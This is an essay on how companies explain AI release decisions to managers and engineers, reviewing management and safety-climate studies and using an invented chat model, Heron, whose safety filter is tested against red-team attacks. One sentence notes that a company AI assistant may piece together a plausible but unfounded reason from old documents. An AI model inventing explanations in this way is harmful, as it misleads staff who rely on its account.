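We can't tell from these figures how much the explanation alone contributed. Kim and Mauborgne averaged the question about explanations with four others into a single score. Their reliability figure of 0.86 implies an average correlation of roughly 0.55 between any two of the five questions, so a manager who received full explanations had usually been consulted as well. The managers also rated their own diligence. Of the 195 managers, 63 had already helped to define due process in the interviews, so they may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The ten-month gap helps, because the managers described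 how head office had treated them before they reported what they did about it.

Besides making managers feel well treated, knowing the reasons for a decision can help them get conflicting targets changed. In an example from one interview, head office asked a subsidiary president to cut prices aggressively in his market. He knew that a competitor based there had attacked the company's own home market, and that a price war would drain the competitor's profits. But the cuts would also make his subsidiary's results look poor, so he proposed that head office judge the unit partly on its contribution to the whole group, and the two sides agreed on new measures. Similarly, a manager needs to know that a release depends on an expensive monitor to make this argument about a target for cutting computing costs.

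*Surprising but true* (Nutt, 1999) examined 356 decisions in medium-sized and large organisations in the United States and Canada, half of which failed. Managers were more likely to fail when they imposed a solution and used their power to push it through than when they made the need for action clear at the outset and got key people to take part. The more successful managers also searched more widely for options, so some of them may have succeeded because they chose a better option, regardless of what they explained.

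### Asking colleagues

People who receive an unexplained decision start trying to work out what it means, which researchers call sensemaking. In *Organizational Restructuring and Middle Manager Sensemaking*, Balogun and Johnson (2004) followed middle managers whose superiors imposed a change from a hierarchical organisation to a decentralised one. The managers began with a shared understanding of how the organisation worked. During the change they split into clusters that understood it differently, and by the end they shared a broad understanding, though differences between groups remained. Balogun and Johnson stress how much of this the managers worked out with their peers. Because this was a qualitative study of one restructuring, it can't show whether a fuller explanation would have kept the clusters closer together.

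Suppose the company that sells Heron, the invented chat model with a filter, tells its managers only that the filter must stay on. Each manager makes a sensible guess about the rest and acts on it. The manager of the filter team hears from a colleague that a regulator insisted on the rule, and will protect whatever the regulator might inspect. The product manager has heard that the chief executive is nervous about a lawsuit, and will care most about embarrassing replies. The infrastructure manager believes the rule will last only until the next version, and won't build anything that lasts.

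Managers often get their news through personal contacts even when official channels exist. For *What is it like for a middle manager* (2019), Callari, Bieder and Kirwan interviewed 48 middle managers, few of them safety managers, at nine European aviation organisations (three aircraft manufacturers, three air traffic control centres, two airlines and an airport). Many said they relied on personal contacts, partly because news reached them sooner and partly because they had more official data than they could use. One said that 90 per cent of his information came from talking to his team. The interviews covered how managers learn about safety in general, so they don't show how often managers had to guess the reason for a decision.

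*Decision Downloading*, by Phillip Clampitt and M. Lee Williams (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2007), describes more directly how rumour takes over. The term means telling employees about a decision that a small group has made in private, as a company must do with a merger. If the group doesn't settle who will tell the staff, rumour and word of mouth become the main channels. Clampitt and Williams drew on a survey of several hundred employees and interviews with dozens of executives, and they were recommending a procedure of their own. Managers can now also ask the company's AI assistant for the reason. If nobody has written it down, the assistant may put together a plausible one from old documents, and the manager can't easily tell whether it is the real one.

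Safety specialists sometimes call middle management the "clay layer", because messages seem to get stuck there as water does above clay. Rezvani and Hudson (2016), in *Breaking the clay layer*, had one middle manager record a month of his working life on an MP3 player. According to Bieder and Callari (2020), in *Individual and environmental dimensions influencing the middle managers' contribution to safety*, he worked for a national oil company. Rezvani and Hudson sorted his interactions with at least 32 other people and groups into 45 kinds of action. Arguing was the most common at 11.6 per cent, followed by wondering at 9.9 and complaining at 9.4. One manager can't represent a profession, and some of his wondering was presumably about equipment rather than decisions. Still, these three made up nearly a third of his recorded actions, so he was doing far more than passing messages along.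 Rezvani and Hudson thought this valuable, and concluded that middle managers act as informal safety auditors who notice trouble early. The same habit would make a manager good at testing the reasons for a release, if somebody supplied them.

### "They decided"

A manager who can't guess a reason they are willing to repeat still has to tell the team about the decision. The easiest way is to attribute it to the people above them: "They've decided the filter stays on. Don't ask me why." This is honest and protects the manager's standing with the team, but the engineers learn little except that their manager isn't convinced.

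Employees also don't learn who made the decision. In *Who are they?*, a small survey published by the Project Management Institute, employees placed key decisions somewhere above their immediate manager but were vague about who made them. The researcher conceded that a larger sample would make the result more credible but argued from experience that it wouldn't change much, which readers have to take on trust. This vagueness matters for a release decision because an engineer who finds that the filter misses a whole class of attacks needs to know whose decision it affects.

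One of the aviation managers told Callari and colleagues that it had been difficult to explain contradictory decisions to his teams, "to explain the impossible". Another saw it as his job to calm his teams by explaining why opinions could conflict and "by giving meaning to the decisions". That is a good habit if the manager knows the reasons, but a manager who doesn't may invent one, which can do more harm than saying "don't ask me why". The engineers will believe the invented reason and start designing around it. If their manager tells them the filter is there to satisfy a regulator, they may well think it safe to switch it off for customers outside that regulator's jurisdiction.

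### Keeping away from the team

Managers can also avoid the conversation. In *When Tough Times Make Tough Bosses*, Folger and Skarlicki (1998) studied why managers often dismiss employees curtly, using a field survey and a scenario study, in which people respond to an imagined situation. When mismanagement rather than outside conditions had caused the layoffs, managers felt more discomfort, expected worse reactions, such as hostile confrontations, and set aside less time for the dismissal meetings. Richter, Koenig and Schieren cite other research showing that managers who carry out layoffs distance themselves both emotionally and physically.

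A layoff is very different from a release decision, and these managers kept their distance more because the reason was embarrassing than because they lacked one. The comparison is closest when a manager suspects that a release was rushed. He could easily cancel the team meeting, send a two-line message and avoid the team for the rest of the week. A manager who was given no reason might do the same to avoid questions he can't answer, though Folger and Skarlicki didn't test that.

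Unfair treatment of managers also seems to affect the people below them. *Procedural fairness, managers' self-esteem, and managerial behaviors following a layoff* (Wiesenfeld, Brockner and Thibault, 2000) reports two studies in organisations that were cutting staff. In the first, unfair procedures were linked to lower self-esteem, more strongly among managers than among other employees, and the researchers attributed the difference to managers' greater commitment to the organisation. In the second, managers who thought the procedures less fair reported doing fewer of the things people need from a manager during change, and their lower self-esteem accounted for the link. The subordinates of the less effective managers thought worse of their immediate working environment.

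The second study is stronger than most in this area because it drew on the subordinates' views as well as the managers'. But it found only a correlation, and a department in serious trouble could make its manager feel unfairly treated and its staff unhappy at the same time. Procedural fairness also covers much more than whether anyone explained the decision. It is reasonable to infer that executives who brief managers badly risk harming the managers' teams as well, but the study doesn't show how large that harm would be.

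A manager who withdraws also loses a source of information. Bhattacharya and Tang (2013), in *Middle managers' role in safeguarding OHS*, studied merchant ships, where senior officers stand between the company and the ordinary crew, known as ratings. Ratings had insecure jobs at the bottom of a steep hierarchy and found it practically impossible to raise a safety concern in a formal setting. Officers who worked alongside them and joined in social activities could get them to speak up. The effect was temporary, and the study concerns the officers' style of leadership, not what the company told them. Engineers at an AI company have more secure jobs than seafarers, but a junior engineer who has noticed something odd about a filter is still more likely to mention it over lunch than at a meeting her manager has cut to ten minutes.

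### Reading the priority from what the company rewards

When nobody explains a decision to a manager, he can still see what his superiors ask about, praise and pay for. If the director calls the filter essential but every Monday asks only how fast Heron replies, the manager will conclude that speed matters more, and his engineers will learn the same from him.

In *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate*, Zohar and Luria (2005) tested much of this reasoning in 36 manufacturing plants that made metal, food, plastic and chemical products. They asked 3,952 production workers in 401 work groups to rate how far top management and their own supervisor each put safety ahead of speed and cost. Over the next three months, observers visited each group seven times at random and recorded how often people were working safely.

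The ratings of top management predicted how safely a group worked, though they explained only about 5 per cent of the differences between groups. Once the researchers added the ratings of supervisors, the model explained 19 per cent, and top management no longer had a detectable effect of its own. Senior managers apparently influenced behaviour on the shop floor through the supervisors. Zohar and Luria argue that workers look for a pattern in what their supervisor does. If he repeatedly suspends safety procedures when production falls behind, they infer that safety comes second, whatever the official policy.

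They asked workers, not supervisors, so the claim that supervisors read their own superiors in the same way is partly conjecture. They proposed studying it as a "cascade", in which each level of management interprets a policy before conveying its own priorities to the level below. Their main support is an earlier study by Zohar, which found that the effect of some leadership styles on a group's safety climate depended on how much priority the leader's immediate superior gave to safety.

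Supervisors who departed from the company's priorities usually did so in favour of safety. Among groups whose rating of their supervisor differed markedly from their rating of top management, 84 per cent rated the supervisor higher. This is hard to reconcile with the overall averages, 3.37 out of 5 for supervisors and 3.69 for top management, unless Zohar and Luria compared standardised scores. If the figure is right, managers left to their own judgement about safety will often be more cautious than the company. In an AI company, that caution would lead to refused improvements and slow products, which executives may take as a reason to overrule the cautious managers next time.

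Groups within a plant also differed less where the plant had more detailed procedures and where workers agreed about top management's priorities. This is weak evidence, because it comes from 36 plants and the correlations were about 0.2. It is consistent with the case for exact release conditions, since a manager who knows that the filter must block more than 92 per cent of attacks has less to infer from his director's questions on Monday.

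### The comparison nobody made

None of these researchers gave the reasons for a decision to some managers and withheld them from others. Kim and Mauborgne measured explanations as one part of fair treatment, and Wiesenfeld and colleagues measured fairness more broadly. Folger and Skarlicki's scenario study comes closest to such an experiment, but it concerned the cause of the layoffs. The aviation and shipping studies report what people told interviewers or how officers led their crews. None of the researchers followed managers after an unexplained decision, so it remains unknown how often managers guess, blame, avoid and infer, and in what order.

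An AI company could run the missing comparison as a training exercise. It would invent a release decision, give half of its managers the full reasons and the other half only the instruction, and then have each manager's team respond to a change that the instruction doesn't cover. Observers who didn't know which managers had received the reasons would judge whether each team had kept the safeguard. Testing this on a real release would be reckless, but an exercise with forty teams would take an afternoon. Until somebody tries it, the case for briefing managers depends partly on the studies and partly on the simpler argument that managers can't pass on reasons they never received, and that the guesses that replace those reasons aren't especially likely to be right.

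### Briefing managers before their teams

Managers need to hear the reasons before their teams do. Clampitt and Williams note that the people who make a decision spend weeks weighing contradictory evidence and get used to the result as it takes shape. Everyone else hears only the final decision. A manager who hears it in the same meeting as her team has no time to understand it before the first question, and she may show her surprise. Even two hours' notice would let her read the record and find the part she doesn't follow.

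Someone who took part in the decision should run the briefing, because a director who heard about it second-hand can repeat the conclusion but can't say what nearly changed it. For Heron, the head of the safety committee might send the one-page record to a dozen managers in the morning and meet them before lunch. She could spend ten minutes on the claim, the conditions and the remaining risk, and half an hour on questions. The meeting would take about eight hours of managers' time in total, so a company will want to keep such meetings for decisions that change what teams may do. A minor update needs only the record and a name to contact.

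The briefing should include the evidence against the decision. Managers will hear it anyway, because the engineer who knows the filter's weak points is on their team. If a manager already knows that the specialists wrote every test attack in English, she can tell the engineer that the committee considered this and set a date for tests in other languages. If she has heard only the favourable evidence, she'll either dismiss a good objection or conclude that the committee missed it. A favourable number may not persuade her anyway. One of the aviation managers said his engineers had run the risk index and the result was fine, but he wasn't confident, because they couldn't reproduce the problem and so didn't fully understand it.

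Managers should be able to question a decision-maker and get answers. In Kim and Mauborgne's interviews, one executive said that being free to challenge head office showed him it was confident its reasoning could stand open scrutiny. Questions can also bring out reasons missing from the record. If a manager asks why the release couldn't wait three weeks and the answer is that a large contract starts on 4 May, somebody should add that reason to the record with the date.

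Some managers won't ask about a decision in front of their peers. SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, warned in July 2026 that managers may agree to a decision in a large meeting without understanding the reasons for it, particularly where people don't openly criticise their superiors. It recommended giving them a short private opportunity to ask questions afterwards. SHRM's advice isn't backed by data, but it is consistent with what Bhattacharya and Tang found among ships' crews, and following it takes little effort.

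Before the meeting ends, the group should agree on what managers may repeat. Otherwise careful managers will share nothing while open ones share too much, and engineers who compare notes will wonder what their own manager is hiding. For Heron, the agreement might look like this.

| What the managers hear | What they may tell their teams |
|---|---|
| The filter blocked 960 of 1,000 test attacks, all in English, and must stay above 92 per cent. | All of it. |
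| Most of the 40 successful attacks used the same trick. | That 40 succeeded, and that the head of testing can say whether a planned change makes things worse. They may not describe the trick. |
| The head of testing wanted to wait three weeks for attacks in other languages. | That the committee discussed waiting, and why the chief executive decided against it. They may name her only if she agrees. |
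| Sales hopes to launch Heron in Brazil in July if those tests go well. | Nothing before the announcement. They answer every question about launch dates with "I can't discuss dates." |

Managers should put the reasons in their own words but keep the numbers and conditions exact. In *Middle Managers, Strategic Sensemaking and Discursive Competence*, Rouleau and Balogun (2011) described, through vignettes from their research, how middle managers persuade others to support a change. They identified two linked activities, "performing the conversation" and "setting the scene", and argued that skill with language isn't enough by itself. For the manager of the filter team, setting the scene might mean raising the decision at the weekly review of the filter's scores, where the people present already understand the 92 per cent limit.

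The briefing must also cover what the company rewards. If the managers' targets for the quarter include halving the filter's delay, somebody has to say what happens to that target if no faster version meets the release conditions. Bieder and Callari cite a study of five industrial companies in which production pressure and overload were among the things that weakened managers' commitment to safety, and support from their superiors was among the things that strengthened it. If a manager gets a clear explanation but his target stays the same, Zohar and Luria's results suggest that his team will end up following the target rather than the explanation.

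### Managers or an announcement to everyone

In a cascade, each manager passes a message down to the next level. A leader can instead tell all staff at once, in a meeting or a written message. In the 1990s, the communication consultants T. J. and Sandar Larkin made the best-known case for relying on supervisors. They argued that front-line employees would rather hear about a change from their immediate supervisor than from a senior executive, and that companies should put their effort into briefing supervisors face to face rather than into videos and mass meetings.

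Zohar and Luria's results support part of this. In the plants they studied, workers' safe behaviour followed their opinion of their own supervisor, and top management affected it only through that opinion. A supervisor also knows the work. The chief executive can explain to four hundred people why Heron has a filter, but she can't tell an engineer with three faster versions of it which ones those reasons rule out.

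But employees may prefer their supervisor because he is familiar or easy to question, even if he doesn't have the right answer. If he hasn't been given the reasons, he will have to guess at them. The effect that Wiesenfeld and colleagues found also works against the cascade, since a manager who resents how the company treated him will be the one explaining its decision. The plant results are evidence both for and against cascades, because groups under the same top management differed considerably. In a cascade, forty managers will each explain the decision differently, and the original purpose is more likely to get lost with each additional level. Cascades are also slow, and the teams at the end of the chain will have heard rumours before their manager speaks to them.

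A direct announcement gives everyone the same words at the same time and shows them who made the decision. But it is weak on detail, because people seldom ask about their own configuration file in front of hundreds of colleagues, and a message general enough for everyone rarely includes what each person needs to do differently. Clampitt and Williams also warn in *Decision Downloading* that trying to inform people quickly often means informing them superficially.

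None of the studies described here compared a cascade with a direct announcement. The two methods serve different purposes for a release decision, so a company can use both within a day. The decision-maker briefs the managers late in the morning and tells all staff in the early afternoon, with the one-page record attached. Each manager meets their team that afternoon or the next morning to work out what the conditions mean for its tasks. Because the record conveys the exact wording better than managers can, they can spend the meeting on questions that only they can answer.

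A company should brief managers only shortly before the announcement, particularly if the news could move a share price. If it has to withdraw a model because someone is exploiting it, everyone who can act needs the instruction at once, with one sentence explaining why, and it can brief managers once the model is offline. A company with thirty technical staff hardly needs to pass the news down through managers at all, because the chief executive can sit down with each team.

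When the reasons are so sensitive that only a few people may know them, an announcement to all staff would say very little, and the managers of the affected teams would have to pass on the decision's conditions in person. These managers need the most careful briefing, because their teams can't check what they say against a published page.

### When no reason comes

Plenty of managers will receive a bare instruction anyway. The manager whose engineer has to halve the cost of monitoring shouldn't ask his director "why?" and leave it there, since the answer will probably be that monitoring is expensive. Narrower questions will get him further:

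- Did the company rely on this monitoring when it decided to release the model, and if so, for what?
- Does that depend on checking every session, on checking whole sessions, or on how quickly an alarm arrives?
- Who took part in the decision and can answer a technical question about it?
- Has anyone already considered and rejected one of these savings?
- If no option halves the cost safely, does the target or the monitoring give way?
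- How much of the answer may I repeat to my team?

The second question matters most here, because each of the engineer's three ways of saving money gives up one of the things named in that question. A director who doesn't know the reasons can still forward the question to someone who does.

In the meantime the manager should tell the engineer what he knows and doesn't know, without inventing a reason or disowning the instruction. He might say, "We've been asked to halve the cost and keep monitoring in place. I don't know yet which parts of the monitoring the release depends on. I've asked the director, and I expect to hear by Thursday. Until then, please measure what each option would save and what it would miss, but don't switch any of them on." This gives her useful work to do without weakening the safeguard.

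If the manager has no answer by the end of Thursday, he should send the director the most cautious reading of the decision in writing: "We're assuming the release depends on checking every session in full and raising alarms as fast as we do now. We'll look only for savings that change neither, and we'll probably miss the target." The director will find that hard to ignore, because the team will probably miss the target if he doesn't reply. If he replies that the assumption is too strict, the manager can ask which part is wrong and who says so. If the director doesn't know the reason either, the question goes to the people who approved the release, and the monitoring stays as it is until one of them answers.

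## Explaining the decision to technical staff

A manager who knows the reasons for a release still has to explain them to the engineers who will act on them. Researchers have studied such explanations since the 1980s, mostly explanations of bad news such as pay cuts and layoffs. They use the term informational justice for how far people feel a decision was explained to them adequately and truthfully. This is separate from whether people think the outcome or the procedure was fair, and from whether the boss was polite.

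An explanation is adequate if it is true, specific enough to use, given in time to act on, and leaves room for questions. Most of the evidence is about informational justice, the feeling of having been properly informed. A convincing lie can produce that feeling as well as the truth does, until someone discovers the lie. An engineer who runs a safeguard needs true, usable reasons even if she already feels well treated.

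### One pay cut, two explanations

Greenberg (1990), in *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity*, studied three factories in the American Midwest owned by one company. After losing two large contracts, the company cut pay by 15 per cent for ten weeks at two of the factories to avoid layoffs.

A random draw decided which of the two factories facing a pay cut would get a thorough explanation. At that factory, the president met the workers for about 90 minutes and spent roughly an hour answering questions. The president showed charts of the company's cash flow, said the cut would apply to everyone and would prevent layoffs, and repeatedly expressed regret. At the other factory, a vice president took 15 minutes, mentioned that the company had lost contracts, and offered to answer one or two questions before catching a plane. Pay at the third factory didn't change.

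Staff from head office measured theft by counting, each week, the tools and supplies that had gone missing without a known cause. During the pay cut the loss was 8.9 per cent at the factory with the short explanation, 5.7 per cent at the one with the long explanation and 3.7 per cent at the third, where pay stayed the same. Losses at the three factories did not differ significantly before or after the cut. If the third factory's loss was the normal level, the long explanation prevented about three-fifths of the extra theft. Twelve of the 52 workers who heard the short explanation resigned during the cut, compared with one at the factory with the long explanation and none at the third.

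Both groups heard the real reason, so Greenberg compared a thin explanation with a full one and didn't test giving no explanation. The meetings also differed in the speaker's rank, the length, the charts and the amount of remorse expressed, so we can't tell which of these mattered. Each condition had only one factory, so a local difference, such as more tolerance of pilfering, could have produced part of the result. Greenberg acknowledged both problems. The theft figures are still harder to distort than questionnaire answers, because the people counting the stock didn't know what he expected to find.

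### Specific, timely, truthful and open to questions

Later experiments tested some of these elements separately. *How Can Explanations Be Used to Foster Organizational Justice?* (Bobocel and Zdaniuk, 2005) reviews two decades of them. Greenberg later found, in work that included a study of a workplace smoking ban, that detailed information and concern for the listener each made an explanation more effective, and that the two effects were additive. Other researchers found that people judged specific explanations more adequate than vague ones.

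Truthfulness is harder to study, because listeners can judge only whether a speaker seems sincere. People in several studies rejected explanations that they found insincere or inadequate. One group of researchers found that the qualities of a good explanation mattered more when people heard it than when they read it, and suggested that listeners pick up cues from the speaker's manner. An engineer may therefore believe a weak reason because her manager presents it well. Letting her read the decision record afterwards gives some protection against this.

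The evidence on timing is mixed. Authors who waited longer for a journal's decision thought the outcome was less fair. Customers who were satisfied with how quickly a company answered their complaint also liked its explanation better, but the actual number of days made no difference. For release decisions, the practical argument for explaining quickly is stronger than the psychological one. An engineer who redesigns a filter on Wednesday needs to know by then, not on Friday, that it must check every reply before the customer sees it.

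The case for leaving time for questions also rests mainly on practice. The company president in Greenberg's study answered questions for an hour, but no experiment in the review tested the effect of that hour separately. If there is time for questions, an engineer can ask about her own task, which the manager may not have thought of.

Who tells people first may also matter. In a study of a restructuring, employees who kept their jobs thought the layoffs were fairer if they first heard about them from their own manager rather than from another source, such as the official announcement. The effect was stronger among those who had a good relationship with that manager 15 months earlier. This is a reason to have managers tell their teams before any announcement, though the managers in the study may simply have explained more or been kinder. It also means that the same explanation will do less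 to make a decision seem fair if the team distrusts the manager giving it.

### "We had no choice" and "we chose this because"

Most explanations of unwelcome decisions are excuses or justifications. A speaker giving an excuse admits that the decision is bad for the listener but denies responsibility for it, as in "We had no choice; the regulator insisted." A speaker giving a justification accepts responsibility but argues that the decision is better than it looks, as in "We chose this because the stricter filter refused too many ordinary questions." The president in Greenberg's study gave an excuse by blaming the pay cut on lost contracts and a justification by arguing that it was better than layoffs, and also apologised.

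*To justify or excuse?* (Shaw, Wild and Colquitt, 2003) is a meta-analysis of 54 independent samples. Explanations strongly affected how fair people thought a decision was and whether they cooperated, retaliated or withdrew, for instance by quitting. Explanations helped more after bad outcomes than after good ones, and excuses helped more than justifications.

A manager who blames a regulator for a release decision may calm the team more effectively than one who describes the choice, but the team then learns nothing about the choice. This is awkward for a company that wants its engineers to understand a release.

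Excuses also carry risks that an average over many studies can hide. In one experiment that Bobocel and Zdaniuk describe, an inadequate excuse for a diversity policy made observers think the policy less fair than if they had heard no explanation. In another, people who imagined a manager refusing their request found him more likeable, but a weaker leader, when he shifted responsibility to others. Customers who had complained to companies reacted better to replies that accepted responsibility than to replies that denied it. Bobocel and Zdaniuk suggest that the best type of explanation may depend on whether people are still deciding if anything is wrong or have already decided whom to blame, but nobody had tested this.

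Sometimes a manager can truthfully say that the company had no choice. If a law forbids the company to offer Heron, the invented chat model, in some country, the manager should name the law so that engineers can work out which customers it covers and notice if it changes. But the chief executive turned down two alternatives when she released Heron, so "we had no choice" would be false as an explanation of the release, and anyone who had read the decision record would know it.

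### Reasons for tedious work

Release conditions create dull work, such as running the same attack tests every month and before each change to the filter, and this work doesn't get people promoted. Educational psychologists have studied whether giving people a reason makes them more willing to do such tasks. Vansteenkiste, Haerens and Reeve (2018) summarise Steingut, Patall and Trimble's (2017) meta-analysis of 23 experiments. People who heard a reason for a task valued it more and felt freer doing it, and these effects were medium-sized, but the effects on engagement and performance were small. By the usual convention, a medium effect means that the average person who heard a reason scores above about 69 per cent of those who didn't, and a small effect means above about 58 per cent.

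However, people who heard a reason felt less competent, though few of the experiments measured this. Perhaps hearing how much depends on a task makes people doubt that they can do it. An engineer who learns that one determined attacker in nine gets past the filter might have this doubt, so the manager should also tell her what she can do about the problem.

Steingut and colleagues found that giving reasons helped more when the task was boring. Reasons also raised engagement more when the speaker acknowledged that people disliked the work, so a manager could say, "I know the monthly test takes a day of your time," before explaining what the test is for. Reasons connected to the listener's own aims worked better than reasons that pressured people to comply.

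Vague reasons can do some harm. In one experiment, pupils in a physical education class who heard only that a new exercise was "important for their future" felt more pressure and guilt about not trying, but didn't come to see the exercise as worthwhile for themselves. Vansteenkiste and colleagues also suspect that reasons people already know can irritate them, though nobody had studied this directly. Engineers at an AI company have heard many times that safety matters, so a manager who repeats it gives them nothing they can use.

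Jang (2008) found that students in a statistics class who had heard a reason for the lesson stayed engaged while the others' attention declined. The students who heard the reason also learned the concepts better, which is the result most relevant to a release. But most of the experiments that Vansteenkiste and colleagues describe involved teachers and students, and the task usually benefited the student. The findings may apply less to an engineer testing a filter, whose work mostly benefits strangers.

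### Supervisors who talk about safety

Trials in heavy industry come closer to a safeguard. *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate* (Zohar and Polachek, 2014) reports one at a company that built steel and aluminium sections for large metal structures. The researchers divided its 26 supervisors at random into two groups of 13. Interviewers phoned seven to nine workers from each team and asked how important safety, speed and teamwork had seemed to their supervisor when they last spoke. Supervisors in one group saw their team's average ratings in two private sessions of 30 to 45 minutes, six weeks apart, and set their own goals. The other group received no feedback until the trial was over.

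Two outside safety consultants, who didn't know which teams were in which group, inspected every team before and after. They rated protection against hazards such as fire, electricity and dangerous materials from 1 to 10. The experimental teams' average rose from 6.01 to 7.79, while the control teams' fell from 6.23 to 6.09. The experimental teams therefore gained about 1.9 points relative to the control teams. This is more than one and a half times the standard deviation of the initial scores, a very large effect for two short conversations. Workers in the experimental group also reported behaving more safely and having less work to do.

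Zohar and Polachek had no injury figures, and they had to cancel a follow-up planned for a year later because the ownership changed. They also reported an average rating of 0.77 for talk about teamwork, which is impossible on a scale that starts at 1, so at least some of the ratings should be treated with caution. The inspection scores don't depend on those ratings.

The feedback in their trial changed how much priority supervisors seemed to give safety when they talked to their teams, so the trial did not test giving reasons. Workers' average rating of the importance of speed fell from 2.27 to 1.41 out of 3, and the gain may have come partly from supervisors pushing less for speed. The researchers did recommend a kind of talk that resembles explanation, in which a supervisor discusses production and safety together and brings in the particular rule that matters for the job, instead of ending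 a talk about deadlines with a general reminder to work safely. The manager of Heron's filter team could copy this by discussing the 92 per cent limit in the same meeting as the target for faster replies.

Other field studies are less specific about what the supervisor did. Bronkhorst, Tummers and Steijn (2018), in *Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention*, analysed data from 520 health-care employees in five organisations. Afterwards, the intervention group reported a better safety climate and safer behaviour than the control group. The programme combined several measures, so the result can't be attributed to talk alone.

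*The Role of Supervisory Support on Workers' Health and Safety Performance* (Haas, 2020) draws on interviews and group discussions with 20 managers and interviews with 48 workers at five US mines. One mine had introduced safety glasses with side shields to keep silica out of workers' eyes. Eye injuries fell, but the workers disliked the glasses. A supervisor recalled that the workers accepted the glasses after hearing the reason for them, and said that explaining it "makes all the difference". Another manager made a point of telling workers why the mine's dust limit was stricter than the legal one, and a worker who remembered such a conversation gave the same reason.

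Workers also wanted more explanation than they got. One said he could do his job without being told more, but "having more information behind the tasks would be helpful". Another had asked why nobody could fix a chute that was spilling sand. His manager answered that the chain of command made changes difficult, which the worker took as an excuse. Haas concluded that advice and information affected miners' behaviour more than emotional support or material rewards did. She had no comparison group and did not measure behaviour, and supervisors have an interest in remembering that their explanations worked.

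### Eight Dutch chemical plants

Sicco van As, a researcher at the University of Groningen, studied eight Dutch chemical plants and found that plants where supervisors talked informally about safety more often tended to have fewer serious accidents. People cite this correlation more widely than they should. A one-page safety sheet published by the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) gives it as −0.65, and *Supervisors and Mid-Managers at the Center of Safety* (2017), a conference paper from a company that was rewriting its safety documents, gives it as −0.64.

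The sheet also gives a rule of thumb that any correlation beyond ±0.2 is usually statistically significant. That is roughly right for a hundred data points, but if the data points are the eight plants, as both summaries suggest, a correlation has to reach about ±0.71 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. The 95 per cent confidence interval around −0.64 then runs from about −0.93 to +0.12, so the data fit anything from a nearly perfect negative relationship to a slight positive one.

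Even in a larger sample, accident rates could affect how much supervisors talk with staff. Supervisors at a plant with few accidents may have more time to chat, and management at a plant with many may have replaced conversation with forms. The sheet came from Larkin Communication, the consultancy of the Larkins, who argued for cascades. Their interest doesn't make the figure wrong, but it may help explain the convenient rule about significance next to it. The finding is a reason to study more plants, but it shouldn't be used to estimate how many accidents a company would prevent.

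The same sheet reports that compliance with written rules on handling hazardous materials rose from 47 to 74 per cent when supervisors personally asked for it. The sheet mentions no explanation with the request, so part of the apparent effect of giving reasons may come from the supervisor's personal attention.

### Acceptance of a bad decision

Most of these researchers measured whether people accepted a decision, not whether the decision was good. Greenberg's workers stole less and stayed in their jobs, but their pay still fell by 15 per cent. A company that releases a dangerous model and explains it well might likewise have calm engineers and few resignations. Angry staff warn executives that something may be wrong, and an explanation that calms them without informing them removes that warning while the danger remains.

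People also accept an explanation for reasons unrelated to its quality. Bobocel and Zdaniuk also discuss a hospital that was giving its nurses more authority. The nurses believed management's account of the change more readily if they trusted management and if their colleagues believed it. Staff could therefore accept a weak safety argument from a popular chief executive that they would not have believed from a less popular one.

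Few results from the studies described here bear on safety itself. The best are the inspection results from Zohar and Polachek's trial, but that trial changed priorities, not explanations. The Dutch correlation concerns accidents but is too uncertain to be strong evidence. The safety glasses example suggests one way acceptance can reduce injuries, because glasses protect only the workers who wear them. None of these studies tested whether staff who knew the reasons for a safeguard kept it working better than staff who knew only the rule.

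The objection is therefore correct about the evidence, but it doesn't follow that companies should explain less. Acceptance helps to keep a sound decision in force, as with the glasses. If the decision is bad, a specific explanation gives critics the facts they need to challenge it. A speech about shared values gives an engineer nothing to check, but if she hears that the filter blocked 960 of 1,000 attacks and that all the attacks were in English, she can test it with attacks in Spanish and report the result.

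That defence fails if the decision-makers choose the facts to suit themselves. A detailed account that leaves out the English-only tests would be both more persuasive and more misleading than a slogan. Staff need to be able to compare what their manager tells them with a record written at the time, and to act when the two don't match.

### Three explanations of Heron's release

The manager of Heron's filter team could pass on only the decision and its conditions:

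"Heron goes out to all customers on 4 May, without tools. The filter stays on for all traffic, including contractors', and must block more than 92 per cent of test attacks."

She could use a slogan instead:

"Heron is our safest model yet. Safety comes first here, so please treat the filter as everyone's responsibility."

Or she could give the full reasons, which takes about a minute and a half:

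"Heron goes out on 4 May, without tools. The filter has to block more than 92 per cent of test attacks before the customer sees anything, and it now blocks 96 per cent. We suspend an account after three blocked replies, so about one determined attacker in nine gets something harmful before that. The chief executive accepts this because the harmful replies save a skilled attacker some time but don't make a beginner dangerous. At 92 per cent it would be two in nine, and she won't accept more than that. We could have had a stricter filter, but it refused one in twelve ordinary security questions. All the test attacks were in English. The committee discussed waiting three weeks to test other languages, but we didn't wait because a large contract starts on 4 May. We'll have those tests by 1 June. If you see people getting more than three tries, or attacks in other languages getting through, I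 need to know the same day. If anyone wants to give Heron a tool, the approval lapses."

Four things might then happen to the team.

| What happens | After the bare decision | After the slogan | After the full reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monthly test gives 91 per cent. | The engineers know the filter has failed its condition. | They don't know whether 91 is bad. | They know it has failed, and can tell the product team that attackers' chances have more than doubled. |
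| Customer support wants to suspend accounts after ten blocked replies instead of three. | They see no conflict with the conditions and agree. | They may feel uneasy but can't say why. | They take it to the committee, because with ten tries about one attacker in three would succeed. |
| A colleague offers a stricter filter that blocks 98 per cent. | They install it, since 98 is above 92. | They install it gladly. | They know the company rejected such a filter, and ask how many ordinary questions this one refuses. |
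| The logs show one person using five accounts. | They see no broken condition. | Somebody might report it. | They report it at once, since fifteen tries give him nearly an even chance. |

In the first case, the bare decision works better than the slogan and takes ten seconds to read out. A manager who has time to pass on only one thing should pass on the exact conditions. In the third case, the slogan is harmful because it encourages the engineers to install a filter that customers will hate. Customers might then press for something weaker.

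Giving the full reasons also has a drawback. An engineer who remembers the one attacker in nine may forget the 92 per cent, so the conditions come at the start.

### When the reason is money

Managers may want to leave the contract that starts on 4 May out of their explanation, and an experiment that Vansteenkiste and colleagues describe seems to support this. People who were told that reading about recycling would save them money and help the community took less interest in the text, and did worse on it, than people who were told only that it would help the community.

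The readers in that experiment heard two reasons for doing the same task, whereas here the contract explains the release date, not why the filter must work. The manager can therefore keep the two apart, as she did in the full explanation. Leaving the contract out is also risky, because engineers talk to the sales team, and once they learn of the contract they'll doubt the rest of what she told them, including the parts about attackers.

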